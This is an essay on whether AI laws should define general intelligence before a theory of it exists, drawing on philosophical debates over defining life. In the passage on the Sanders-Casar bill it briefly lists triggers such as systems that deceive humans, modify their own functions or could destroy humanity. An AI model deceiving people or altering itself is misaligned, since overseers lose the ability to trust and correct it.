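# Should AI regulation define general intelligence before a theory of it exists?

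## What a legal definition does, and what is unsettled about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds them. Researchers have no agreed test for either, and no accepted theory of what general intelligence is, in machines or in people. Legislators are nevertheless writing such terms into bills and statutes. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a US Senate bill, defines "Artificial General Intelligence", according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, and the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of "general-purpose AI models". Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a good legal definition is possible before a theory exists, and about what the law should contain in the meantime.

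A single bill can define the systems it covers in very different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence in the United States permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their bill, applies the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The text they introduced on 23 September 2026 is narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI that only equals people would therefore be banned under the summary but not under the text, unless it is that dangerous. The bill would also pause work on any system whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, whatever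 its abilities. A company can check that number in its own computing records, but to establish that a system beats people in most domains, somebody has to settle which domains count, which people to compare it with and how to run the comparison.

### What a definition does in a statute

A definition in a statute determines whether duties and penalties apply to someone, whereas a dictionary entry records how people use a word. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when it starts to apply. The operative clause uses a term ("this regulation applies to AI"), and a definition elsewhere in the text gives its meaning ("AI means ..."). The law's trigger is the condition that determines whether its duties apply.

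The trigger a law uses can single out particular companies. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, puts extra duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million users a month. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators from the policy group Aspen Digital, compares this rule with the way the EU AI Act covers a few major AI developers based on the amount of computation behind their models.

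When a law's duties begin also depends on what triggers them. A developer can estimate a training run's computation before starting it, so duties tied to computation can begin early. Duties tied to what a system can do cannot begin until someone has built and tested the system, which is too late if the law is meant to stop anyone from building it. A law about uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, applies only once someone puts a system to that use.

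A prosecutor would also have to prove that a system met the definition in the Sanders-Casar ban, whose violators, Stan reports, could face up to 20 years in prison. In *The Tricky Task of Defining AI in the Law*, Gerke and Feldman examined three US bills from 2017 and 2018 whose definitions of AI included machines that think like humans. They object that nobody could ever prove that a machine does. We cannot prove it of other people either, and Alan Turing called our belief that they think a "polite convention". An agency that had to prove a machine thinks could hardly win a case, or would quietly replace the statute's test with an easier one.

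Courts can also throw out a definition that is too vague. Under US constitutional law a statute fails if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926, and EU law has a parallel principle of legal certainty. Schuett derives requirements for legal definitions from such rules. Definitions must be precise and understandable, and must cover neither too much nor too little. Under good drafting practice, officials should also be able to apply a definition with the information they normally have, and it should remain usable as technology changes. These requirements can conflict. A definition that names one programming technique is easy to apply but may soon be out of date, while a broader one lasts longer but leaves more to argue about.

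In the United States, courts used to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and Adams and colleagues conclude that legislators now have to get definitions right in the text itself.

### Covering too much and too little

Suppose a town wants to stop dogs from biting children in a playground, so it bans every dog that weighs more than 20 kilograms. The warden can enforce the ban with only a set of scales. But the ban is over-inclusive, meaning it covers cases it was not meant to reach, such as a Labrador that has never bitten anyone. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses cases it was meant to reach, such as a bad-tempered terrier. Both faults depend on the rule's purpose. If the town had wanted to protect the grass from heavy animals, the same limit might have worked well.

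The weight limit is a threshold, a trigger stated as a number. Weight is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The town could instead ban "dangerous dogs", which targets the danger directly but leaves owner and warden to argue over each animal. The counterpart in AI law is a functional criterion, a trigger stated as what a system can do, usually by comparison with people. The town could also give the warden a list of signs to check, such as a previous bite or a habit of lunging at strangers. An operational list in AI law similarly names abilities or criteria that an official can check one by one.

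Sanders and Casar's bill uses all of these. Besides the comparison with people and the count of operations, it bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to modify its own functions, deceive humans, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Definitions of AI have mostly been too broad. Gerke and Feldman point out that if a machine need only act like a human in one respect to count as AI, a pocket calculator qualifies because it does sums. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel collected one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would include a dollar-store calculator, and another third did not define the term at all.

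Those figures need some care because Weitzel's collection includes national strategies and international agreements as well as binding rules, and a loose definition in a strategy paper burdens no one. Other terms can also narrow a statute's reach. Adams and colleagues stress that terms such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often matter as much as the definition of AI itself. A law may count a calculator as AI and still place no duties on its maker. A broad definition does harm when no other term limits what the law covers.

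### How legislators have defined AI so far

Bills in the US Congress mentioned artificial intelligence as early as the 1970s without defining it. Adams and colleagues date the first definition in Congress to 2018, in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, although Gerke and Feldman describe one in a 2017 bill. The 2018 act became law. According to the handbook, almost every later definition descends from four families, the oldest of which is the act's.

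The definition has five parts, and a system needs to meet only one of them. They cover systems that either work in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight or learn from data; systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or communication; systems designed to think or act like a human; techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task; and systems designed to act rationally. Much of this comes from a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which sorts the field by whether systems think or act, and whether they do so humanly or rationally. That makes sense for a survey of research traditions but is very broad for a law. The breadth did little damage, though, because the Defense Department wanted the definition to provide a common vocabulary for planning and budgets and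 a basis for appointing a senior official for AI.

The second family of definitions began with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In 2019 the United States and forty-eight other countries adopted its non-binding recommendation, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that humans set. Congress built on this wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and executive orders under Joe Biden and Donald Trump drew on that act. The EU adopted the OECD definition for its AI Act and added tiers of risk.

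A third approach is to set the technology aside and consider how decisions affect people. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill, did this by covering "automated decision systems." After ChatGPT was released in 2022, the OECD had to revise its definition to make sure it covered programs that generate text and images, but the bill needed no update.

The most recent family of definitions, general-purpose AI, comes from the EU AI Act. Older systems handled only narrow kinds of input and output. Adams and colleagues compare the change to the step from a calculator to a general-purpose computer: the more a model can do, the less its developer can foresee what others will do with it, and the harder it is to say who is responsible for the result. California and New York have since passed laws on "foundation" and "frontier" models. This is the only family that makes generality itself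 a reason to regulate, and its drafters counted computation because no one had a measure of generality.

Adams and colleagues found that legislative staff reuse old definitions wholesale or with light edits, often with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. Phrases written to organise a defence budget have ended up in laws with quite different aims. A definition of general intelligence would probably also be reused, without its caveats.

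### Ideal, stipulative and working definitions

People who ask for a definition of AGI may be asking for different things. An ideal definition gives conditions that are each necessary and jointly sufficient for a term to apply. For example, a number is even if and only if it is divisible by two. Few words outside mathematics have a definition this precise.

A stipulative definition assigns a meaning by decision, whatever the word ordinarily means. For example, a traffic code may define "night" as the period from half an hour after sunset to half an hour before sunrise. Drivers may find this definition inconvenient, but it cannot be factually wrong.

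People also use working definitions, which they adopt for a stated purpose and expect to change, without claiming to say what the thing really is. Doctors use one when they diagnose an illness by its symptoms before anyone knows its cause. Once someone finds the cause, doctors revise the list of symptoms, and some patients turn out to have had a different illness.

Every statutory definition is stipulative in form, because a legislature gives the word its meaning by enacting it. Congress could define AGI as any model above a certain size, and that definition would hold for the purposes of that act. The disagreement is over whether legislators should try to match the true borders of general intelligence or draw any line that serves the law's aim.

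That presupposes that general intelligence has true borders, which it does only if it is a natural kind, a category whose members are fixed by nature and not by human convention. Water is a natural kind, so chemists could discover that a clear liquid everyone took for water was something else. "Weed" is not, because whether a plant counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want and not on anything botanists could discover. If general intelligence is like water, a statute written today may draw its line in the wrong place, and a later theory could show where. If it is like weeds, no theory will reveal such an error, and legislators have no reason to wait for one.

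### General intelligence without a theory

John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The systems researchers later built were mostly good at one thing each. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with reviving and popularizing the term "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish a hoped-for system of broad ability from this "narrow" AI. The term named a goal, and nobody had specified how to measure it.

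The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) still varies from author to author. Doker finds definitions based on understanding, on learning from experience and on performing any task a human can, all of which are open to interpretation. Schuett uses AGI for systems that "achieve or exceed" human performance, which makes superintelligence a type of AGI, but in the usage that Roll Call describes, superintelligence begins where AGI ends. Authors don't agree on the meaning of "intelligence" either. Weitzel recalls that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected seventy-one definitions of it in 2007 and added a seventy-second when they tried to distil them into a universal one.

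Psychologists disagree about the nature of human intelligence, so comparing machines with people does not settle what general intelligence is. They agree that someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and many summarise this with a single number, the g-factor, but they dispute what it measures. The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed instead that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal. Doker sides with Gardner and cites research in which people did badly on abstract probability problems but much better when the same problems came in a familiar social setting. That is some evidence that human ability is a bundle of specialised skills, but it does not answer psychologists' main objection to Gardner, which is that scores on different tests rise and fall together.

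The word "exceeds" is a problem for legislators because it suggests a single scale. Doker argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single number can rank two minds. A drafter can try to avoid this problem by counting domains and asking whether a system wins in most of them, as Sanders and Casar do, but the answer then depends on how the domains are divided. A system that is superb at mathematics and poor with people may pass if mathematics counts as ten domains and conversation as one, but fail if mathematics counts as a single domain.

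A theory of general intelligence would have to remove that arbitrariness. It would explain why abilities go together in people and predict whether they should also go together in a machine with a different make-up and learning history. It would also let an examiner use a system's results on some tasks to predict how it will do on tasks nobody has tried, much as the theory of molecules let chemists identify which unfamiliar samples were water. Without such a theory, a good score on a set of tests is evidence of how the system does on those tests, and extending the result to similar tests is a guess of uncertain quality.

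Legislators can respond in three ways. They can wait for a theory, because any definition written without one may only put today's confusion into law. They can adopt working definitions, each tied to the purpose of a particular law and open to revision, because the risks may arrive before a theory does. Or they can leave general intelligence out of the statute and regulate particular risks, uses and abilities. Schuett recommends this last approach, doubting that any definition of general intelligence could be precise enough for a court.

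## The case for waiting for a theory, as made about life

The fullest argument for waiting for a theory before defining a term is about life, not intelligence. Biologists disagree about what life is, and anyone searching for it on another planet has to decide what would count as finding it. In *Defining 'Life'* (2002), the philosopher Cleland and the astrobiologist Chyba argue that the dispute cannot end until biologists have a theory of living things, just as nobody could say exactly what water was before chemists had a theory of molecules.

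### Why definitions of life keep failing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* estimates that scientists and philosophers have proposed perhaps thousands of definitions of life. Critics usually refute them with counterexamples. A definition based on taking in fuel and giving off waste would include fire, and one based on building ordered structures would include crystals. Defenders of a definition can dismiss such a case as an unimportant exception, but Cleland and Chyba reply that this adds a criterion missing from the definition.

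Many researchers who study the origin of life prefer a definition that the biochemist Gerald Joyce formulated in 1994 and NASA later used, that life is "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". Mules are a problem for this definition because they are sterile and so cannot evolve. A defender can reply that a mule is a "living entity" without being "life", but Cleland and Chyba want a reason for that distinction beyond saving the definition. They add that biologists would hardly declare organisms lifeless for evolving in some non-Darwinian way. A lander testing for life would also have to wait a very long time to see whether anything in the soil evolves. Cleland and Chyba do not think this objection decisive, since someone may yet devise a quicker test.

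They explain all these failures using the philosophy of language. Defining a word means analyzing a concept that its speakers already have. This works for "bachelor", because people invented the category and being a bachelor consists only of what they have in mind. The word has vague edges, such as how old a bachelor must be, but nobody could discover that bachelors are really married. People can, however, be wrong about a natural kind. In the seventeenth century scholars still debated whether bats were birds, and without a good account of the anatomy of either group, bats looked more like birds than like rodents.

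Before molecular theory, someone trying to define water could have listed the properties by which people recognise it, such as being wet, having no smell or taste, and quenching thirst. But a different liquid might have had all of these properties, and another author would have listed different ones. Nobody could have shown which properties were essential. Cleland and Chyba call the result "interminable bickering".

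Molecular theory ended the argument by identifying water as H2O. This covers steam and ice, including forms of ice that exist only under high pressure, and it helps explain why seawater behaves differently from stream water. Cleland and Chyba stress that chemists discovered that water is H2O and did not simply decide to use the word in a new way. The everyday word "water" still covers liquids that contain much besides H2O.

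On this account, biologists are where chemists were before molecular theory. They also have only one example to work from, because all known life on Earth seems to descend from a common ancestor. They can't tell which of its features all life must have and which are accidents of Earth's history. Cleland and Chyba expect progress to come from making lifelike systems in the laboratory and finding life elsewhere.

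The argument depends on life being a natural kind, and its proponents don't claim to know that it is. "Perhaps life is not a natural kind", they write, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Nobody can be sure that a theory of life is possible without doing the research, so a person who waits for one may wait forever. Pragmatists reply that a definition can be useful in the meantime, even if a later theory overturns it.

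### The Viking landers

Cleland and Chyba's practical example is NASA's Viking mission, which put two landers on Mars in 1976. It is still the only direct search for life beyond Earth, according to Levine's *50 years ago, the Viking missions began our search for life* (2026). Each lander carried three biology experiments to detect microbes processing food or gas. A positive result required a reaction in fresh soil and none in soil that the lander had first sterilised with heat.

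Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat's Labeled Release experiment gave that result. The lander added a nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon to the soil, and radioactive gas came off, as it would if microbes were eating the nutrients. When the lander first heated the soil to 160 °C for three hours, enough to kill any known bacteria, no gas came off. Levin and Straat concluded that they had found life. But after a second dose of nutrients, the soil released no new gas, and about 30 per cent of the gas already in the chamber disappeared. Nobody had expected this, and Cleland (2019) observes in *Moving Beyond Definitions in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* that it was hard to explain with or without microbes.

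Most of the team decided against life because of a different instrument, which heated soil to as much as 500 °C and identified the vapours. It detected no Martian organic molecules (the carbon compounds that all known organisms are made of) above a few parts per billion. Gerald Soffen, the project scientist, had fought to keep this instrument on the mission. According to NASA's official history, which Solar Views reproduces, he argued that positive biology results could not indicate life if the soil contained no organic compounds. Harold Klein, who led the biology team, wrote in 1978 that without the other experiments scientists would almost certainly have taken the Labeled Release data as presumptive evidence of biology. Klein and most of his colleagues attributed those data to an oxidising chemical in the soil. The team did not agree easily. In Science News' *NASA seems to be backing away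 from hunting for life on Mars*, Ben Clark, an astrobiologist who worked on one of Viking's geology experiments and shared an office wall with the biologists, recalls loud arguments.

Cleland and Chyba argue that the vapour instrument, though not designed to detect life, became a life detector with a built-in biochemical definition, under which a sample without organic molecules contained no life. Later tests showed that a negative result was weak evidence, because the instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil, more than some Antarctic soils contain. Glavin, Buch and Mahaffy (2004) put the figure at several million in *Detecting Organic Compounds in Martian Soil Analogues Using Gas Chromatography Mass Spectrometry*.

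The instrument may have detected organic molecules without anyone realising. A later lander, Phoenix, found perchlorate on Mars, a salt that breaks down organic compounds when heated. In 2010 Rafael Navarro-González showed that this reaction produces carbon dioxide and a little methyl chloride. Viking had recorded both, but its scientists thought the methyl chloride came from leftover cleaning solvent. Navarro-González told Chromatography Online that the soil probably held about a thousand times more organic matter than the Viking team thought, roughly as much as soil in the Atacama Desert.

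The dispute is still open after fifty years. Benner (2026) says in *The Viking Experiments on Mars* that the consensus against life rests on early misreadings of the data. Others argue, in a paper excerpted by B2B Local, that perchlorate and other oxidants explain the results without life. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the Labeled Release result inconclusive.

The Viking results support Cleland and Chyba's argument only in part. A theory of life would not have made the instrument more sensitive or revealed the perchlorate, and Martian microbes may well consist of organic molecules, as the definition assumed. The definition mattered afterwards, when scientists let one doubtful measurement outweigh an experiment that had met criteria set before launch. In Cleland's view, Levin and Straat made a similar mistake by assuming that meeting those criteria settled the question.

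### Tentative criteria in place of a definition

In her 2019 article, Cleland proposes that scientists keep looking for life while they lack a theory of it, using tentative criteria instead of a definition. The criteria are meant to pick out things that are hard to sort into living and non-living and deserve a closer look, rather than to do the sorting as a definition would. She says scientists should apply many criteria together, choose them to suit the planet, and revise or drop them as evidence comes in.

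Her example is a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica. It contains tiny magnetite crystals, unusually pure and uniform, much like those that some bacteria on Earth make and use as compasses. In 1996 some researchers interpreted them and other features of the rock as signs of ancient Martian microbes. Other researchers then made similar crystals without any organism, and most astrobiologists now reject the biological explanation. Cleland thinks the crystals were still worth investigating. Scientists can now tighten the criterion for biological magnetite, for instance by looking for crystals lined up in chains. Cleland would have treated the Labeled Release result the same way, as an anomaly, and investigated the biological explanation as seriously as the chemical one. She concedes that her method is unlikely to give a quick or decisive answer.

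The chemist Jan Spacek went further, arguing that astrobiologists should stop using the word "life" because nobody can define it. Cleland (2022), in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'*, answers that scientists cannot strictly define water either, yet the word is useful. A single molecule of H2O has no temperature or pressure, and even the purest water contains other particles, because some of its molecules split into ions. In a second reply, she argues that replacing "life" with terms from today's biochemistry would blind scientists to unfamiliar forms of life. They might one day discover that "life", like "jade", covers more than one kind of thing. Mineralogists stopped using "jade" after learning that it named two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, though jewellers kept it.

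Her remarks on water also give reason to expect less from a theory. Molecular theory explains how water behaves, and people can use that explanation to work out what to say about puzzling samples, but even that theory did not supply an ideal definition of water.

In a comment on her article, Spacek asked what anyone would gain or lose by calling an unfamiliar evolving chemistry "life". The label may make very little difference in a laboratory, but in a statute it determines who has to obey the law.

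### Machery's dilemma

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2012) that searching for a definition is a mistake. He says "life" is either an everyday concept, which nobody can define, or a scientific one, for which a definition may be possible but would be pointless.

His case about everyday concepts rests on psychology. If people understood "murder" through a definition, such as "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill". Experiments found no difference. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than odd ones, which a definition does not explain. Psychologists have several rival theories of concepts, but in nearly all of them people classify things by their resemblance to typical cases, or by what best explains their properties, rather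 than by necessary conditions. A philosopher could save a definition by rejecting the judgements that don't fit it, but there are many ways to do that, each leading to a different definition, and no way to choose among them.

Machery sees an "embarrassment of riches" among scientific concepts of life. Researchers on the origin of life want a definition loose enough to include the simplest early systems. Researchers on artificial life, who write programs that copy themselves and compete for computer memory, need a strict one, or critics will say that their creations qualify too easily. A definition based on evolution works in a laboratory, where scientists can watch generations pass, but is of little use to a Mars lander. Machery expects each discipline to settle on its own definition, and no neutral discipline exists to pick the correct one. He has some sympathy for letting each field use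 whichever definition suits it, but says that doing so means giving up on the question of what life is.

He adds that a definition does not always give sharp boundaries. People who define a "flog" as anything blue and square will still argue about turquoise squares, because "blue" is vague. A ban on systems that beat people "in most domains" is open to the same objection.

Cleland and Chyba could accept much of this, since they don't want to define the everyday concept. But they rely on it when they object that mules are alive, where they appeal to what most people would say and not to any theory. Machery points out that they and many others mix everyday and theoretical concepts. His prediction that the sciences will never converge on one definition is less secure. Brewers, sailors and doctors care about different properties of water, but one chemical theory serves them all. If an equally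 powerful theory of life emerged, each discipline might adopt its terms. Machery answers that nature often allows more than one useful classification, which is true but leaves open whether life is such a case.

### What people think life is

Machery inferred what people think about life from general theories of concepts. *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?* (Beisbart and Reuter, 2021) tested his conclusions in four experiments. When 102 people were asked which features characterise living things, the most common answers were growth, breathing, reproduction and nutrition, and few mentioned cells. Another group estimated what percentage of species have each feature. About two-thirds said that every species consists of cells and of organic matter, while only about half said that every species grows or reproduces. A third group rated how surprised they would be to learn of a species that lacked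 a given feature, and a lack of cells was rated the most surprising.

In the last experiment, participants read about a newly discovered or newly created entity that lacked one feature and rated whether it was alive. On average, they judged an entity alive even if it could not reproduce or took in no nutrition. They were divided about entities without cells, which 52 per cent judged alive and 36 per cent judged not alive.

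Beisbart and Reuter conclude that people treat life as a natural kind. People recognise living things by visible features such as growth, but assume that some hidden nature makes them alive and leave it to scientists to find out what that is. On this reading, people would change their minds about whether life requires cells if scientists told them to, which would explain why so many accepted life without cells.

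The paper presents this as the best explanation of its data, not as something the data prove. The participants were native English speakers, mostly from Western countries, who may defer to science more than others do. The last three experiments also excluded roughly half of the people recruited, mainly for wrong answers to questions such as what share of species consist of atoms. With these people included, the share who thought that all species have cells fell to about 52 per cent. Even if most people believe that life is a natural kind, they could be wrong.

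The findings support Machery on one point, because people did not clearly treat any feature as necessary for life. But they weaken his dilemma, which treats the everyday and scientific concepts as separate. If ordinary people mean by "life" whatever scientists discover it to be, a scientific answer would also settle the everyday question, provided scientists agreed on it.

### AI researchers who reject the term AGI

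Some AI researchers make a similar complaint about AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement about what researchers are trying to build. They deliberately offer no definition of their own, and they quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who writes that "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like".

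Much of the difficulty in defining general intelligence comes from the word "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers have meant by it, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and handling many kinds of input. A system could be general in one of these ways and not in another, yet most papers do not specify which meaning they use. Psychologists have not agreed on what intelligence is either, so AI developers choose definitions that suit their tests or products. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports from December 2024, its agreement with Microsoft instead required systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

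This dispute resembles the arguments about water before molecular theory, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not expect a theory to end it. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, concepts that include a judgement about what is desirable. People who disagree about AGI may therefore disagree about politics and ethics, which no discovery about minds would settle. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people help choose them. They admit that a better account of AGI might avoid some of these problems, but think the word would still attract hype, however carefully defined.

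They also cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among critics who object that people claiming to build an equivalent of human intelligence often ignore disputes about it among psychologists and cognitive scientists. That objection concerns the scientific standing of such claims and does not address whether a legislature may define AGI for its own purposes.

Cleland, Chyba and Machery do not advise legislators, so anyone who wants Congress to wait for a theory has to argue separately that their reasoning about science applies to law. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come closest to discussing legislation when they consider a proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues to grade AI in levels, as engineers grade self-driving cars. They remark that standards for the whole of society could centre on the specific risks those standards address. They mean standards in general, not statutes,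 but a legislator who followed the remark would start by naming a risk and might never need the term AGI.

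## The case for working definitions without a theory

Cleland, Chyba and Machery all treat a definition of life as a way to sort living things from everything else. Other philosophers of biology reply that scientists mostly use definitions for other purposes, such as planning an experiment or choosing what an instrument should measure. A definition can serve those purposes well without being final, and perhaps without being true. Legislators who accept this have less reason to wait for a theory of general intelligence, since they too want a definition for a practical purpose.

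### What scientists use definitions for

In a 2016 paper, *Life is hard*, the philosopher Kelly Smith called opponents of defining life "definitional pessimists". *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life* (Schoenmakers, 2023) sorts their objections into claims that such definitions are arbitrary, useless, impossible, harmful or premature. The ecologist Rob Hengeveld, for example, says he never needed a definition while studying ground beetles. Schoenmakers agrees that someone who studies arctic foxes doesn't need to ask whether the foxes are alive. But the question does come up in fields that work near the border between living and nonliving things, such as synthetic biology (where scientists build or rebuild organisms), research on life's origin, and astrobiology.

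Smith argues that the pessimists' standard, an ideal definition, is a logician's ideal, and that holding biologists to it misrepresents the living world. *What are definitions of life good for?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) makes the same point about species. Every atom of gold has the same atomic number, so chemists can define gold by it. But species evolve and vary from one population to another, and biologists group organisms differently depending on what they are studying. They have no agreed general definition of a species, yet they use the concept all the time.

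The species example is a stronger argument against requiring an ideal definition than against requiring a theory. Biologists know why species lack sharp boundaries because the theory of evolution explains how one species turns into another. Without that theory, a naturalist with a specimen that was hard to classify could not tell whether the definition was flawed or the boundary itself was unclear in nature.

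Leonardo Bich and Sara Green described an alternative kind of definition of life in 2018. They call it operational because its criteria must correspond to something researchers can observe or do. Some criteria are necessary in the ordinary sense, and others are "satisficing". Schoenmakers quotes their explanation that these are "the minimum requirements necessary to achieve a certain goal". A team trying to build a cell might count a droplet as alive if it takes in nutrients, grows and divides. Another team, interested in evolution, might require that the droplet's descendants inherit mutations. Each team can use its own definition for its project without saying the other is wrong.

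Knuuttila and Loettgers think this account is too narrow, since astrobiologists do much of their work outside the laboratory. They point to "transdisciplinary" definitions, which help scientists from different disciplines communicate. One example is NASA's definition of life as self-sustained and able to evolve. It does not explain "self-sustained", so one scientist can read it as metabolism and another as self-replication, and both can still work on the same programme. Drafters of a criminal statute could not leave a term open in this way, because a law that means different things to different readers risks being void for vagueness.

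Knuuttila and Loettgers call a definition diagnostic if it tells scientists what to look for with the instruments they have. Astronomers cannot collect soil from planets around other stars, but when such a planet passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, where gases absorb particular wavelengths. Astronomers therefore work with a minimal definition, that living things have a metabolism that gives off gases, and look for gases such as oxygen and methane. Giving off methane does not make something alive, and geological processes release it too, so astronomers also have to learn about the planet's temperature and chemistry before they can interpret the gas.

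Knuuttila and Loettgers see a similar lesson in the Viking missions. Cleland blamed the confusion on definitions, but they say scientists looking for life also need to understand a planet's inorganic chemistry. The later discovery of perchlorate on Mars supports their view. They acknowledge, though, that a search for metabolic gases relies on a necessary condition of life that scientists took from organisms on Earth.

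In the interview *Q&A*, the chemist Benner (2010) says that someone trying to identify water may find it more useful to know that it freezes at 0 °C, boils at 100 °C and has a density of one gram per cubic centimetre than to know that it is H2O. But he also agrees with Cleland and Chyba that a definition has value only within a theory that gives its terms meaning. Seawater shows why both remarks are right. It fails the test because it freezes below 0 °C, which a chemist can explain by the salt dissolved in it. Someone with only the test could not tell whether seawater was impure water or another substance.

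### The minimal cell

Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted to find the smallest set of genes a cell can live on. Schoenmakers describes how they reduced the genome of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, from 985 genes to 473 and put it into a genome-free cell of a related species. The cell grew and divided. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,100 genes, and a human has about 20,000.

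To choose which genes to delete, the team had to decide what counts as living. They called a gene essential if the cell needed it to grow and divide, but they did not claim that growth and division are what life really is. Under this definition, genes that help the wild bacterium survive droughts, temperature changes, food shortages and viruses became candidates for deletion, because an incubator protects the cell from these.

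Of the remaining genes, 48 per cent preserve or use the cell's genetic information, 18 per cent serve its membrane and 17 per cent its metabolism. The other 79 genes, also 17 per cent, had no known function when the team published its results in 2016. Schoenmakers cites them in answer to Cleland's worry that definitions blind scientists to the unfamiliar. The team's definition led it to genes that the cell needs for reasons nobody understood.

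That answer is good but limited. The experiment could reveal surprises only about growth and division. It could not show the importance of a gene that matters in a drought, because the team had already decided that such genes did not count. Schoenmakers also overstates the result by writing that biologists now know the lower limit for viable life to be 473 genes. That number holds for one kind of bacterium in one kind of laboratory, and a team that began with another species or a harsher environment might have reached a different one.

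The word "life" helps to explain why the team checked whether cells grew and divided and not, say, whether they changed colour, even if the check itself didn't require the word. John Glass, a senior scientist at the institute, wrote that the aim was to find out how a minimal organism "is capable of life". The team had a rough idea of life, picked a part of it that they could test, and learned something about that part.

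### Whether useful definitions add up to progress

In 2021 Alba Amilburu, Álvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo objected that the pragmatists expect too little from definitions. According to Schoenmakers, they argue that a definition that suits one project cannot separate life from non-life in general or help to unify biology, so it does not improve "our understanding of what life actually is". It also makes research programmes harder to compare, because each uses its own definition. And it does not explain why people find life so hard to define and argue about it so much.

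Scientists and philosophers have proposed conflicting definitions of life. One that Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo helped write in 2004 centres on self-reproducing, autonomous agents. Knuuttila and Loettgers note that it excludes viruses, which have no metabolism of their own. John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley see life as collaboration, and count viruses as living because they take part in their hosts' metabolism. Knuuttila and Loettgers do not find this conflict troubling, because scientists often use models that contradict each other. They think the main purpose of both definitions is to develop a theoretical idea, not to classify viruses.

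Schoenmakers answers Amilburu and her co-authors point by point. Biologists have explained a great deal about organisms without a unified theory or agreement on where life begins. Loose definitions such as NASA's let researchers compare programmes. He says the controversy continues because people keep looking for an ideal definition that nobody can have.

He then proposes a different measure of progress, taken from the philosopher Heather Douglas. She holds that science progresses as people become better able to predict events and intervene in them. Theories are often replaced, but people rarely lose an ability once they have it. On this view, a definition of life contributes to progress if it helps researchers gain such abilities, and definitions need not become truer over time. Schoenmakers adds that people who think science aims at truth can accept this too, because a false definition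 may still lead to true discoveries.

The work of the biologist Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, complicates the pessimists' argument. He wrote in 2012 that he had "not seen that efforts to define life have contributed at all" to understanding how chemistry became biology. Yet Schoenmakers finds two requirements for life behind Szostak's own experiments: a distinct unit on which natural selection can act and a way to pass on information. Szostak and his colleague Sheref Mansy therefore work with tiny fatty compartments and genetic molecules. In 2008 they and their colleagues reported compartments that took in the building blocks of a genetic molecule and added them to a strand inside.

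Schoenmakers only partly answers Amilburu and her co-authors, who want to know what life is. He replies that researchers can make progress without knowing, and admits that his account will not satisfy anyone who believes in a single true definition. His answer should appeal more to legislators, who want to control something rather than explain it. But people can judge a definition by its usefulness only if they can check the results. The scientists at the Venter Institute could see whether their cells divided, while legislators who draw a line around dangerous AI systems may learn that it is in the wrong place only after a system they permitted has done harm.

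### Several definitions at once

Schoenmakers extends his argument from research to public decisions, some of which depend on values. People who believe in souls, or who think that life is more than chemistry, are likely to reject a policy based on one scientific definition of life. He thinks they would find common ground with scientists more easily if nobody insisted on a single definition. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and some people might lose trust in scientists who use several definitions.

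Schoenmakers's argument about risk is more concrete. A synthetic cell has not evolved alongside the organisms around it, so its makers can't easily predict how it will behave among them. If they think of the cell essentially as something that grows and divides, they may overlook unrelated hazards. Researchers who think of life mainly as evolution would be more likely to ask how the cell's descendants might change. He concludes that a field that uses several definitions is less likely to miss a hazard than one that has settled on a single definition.

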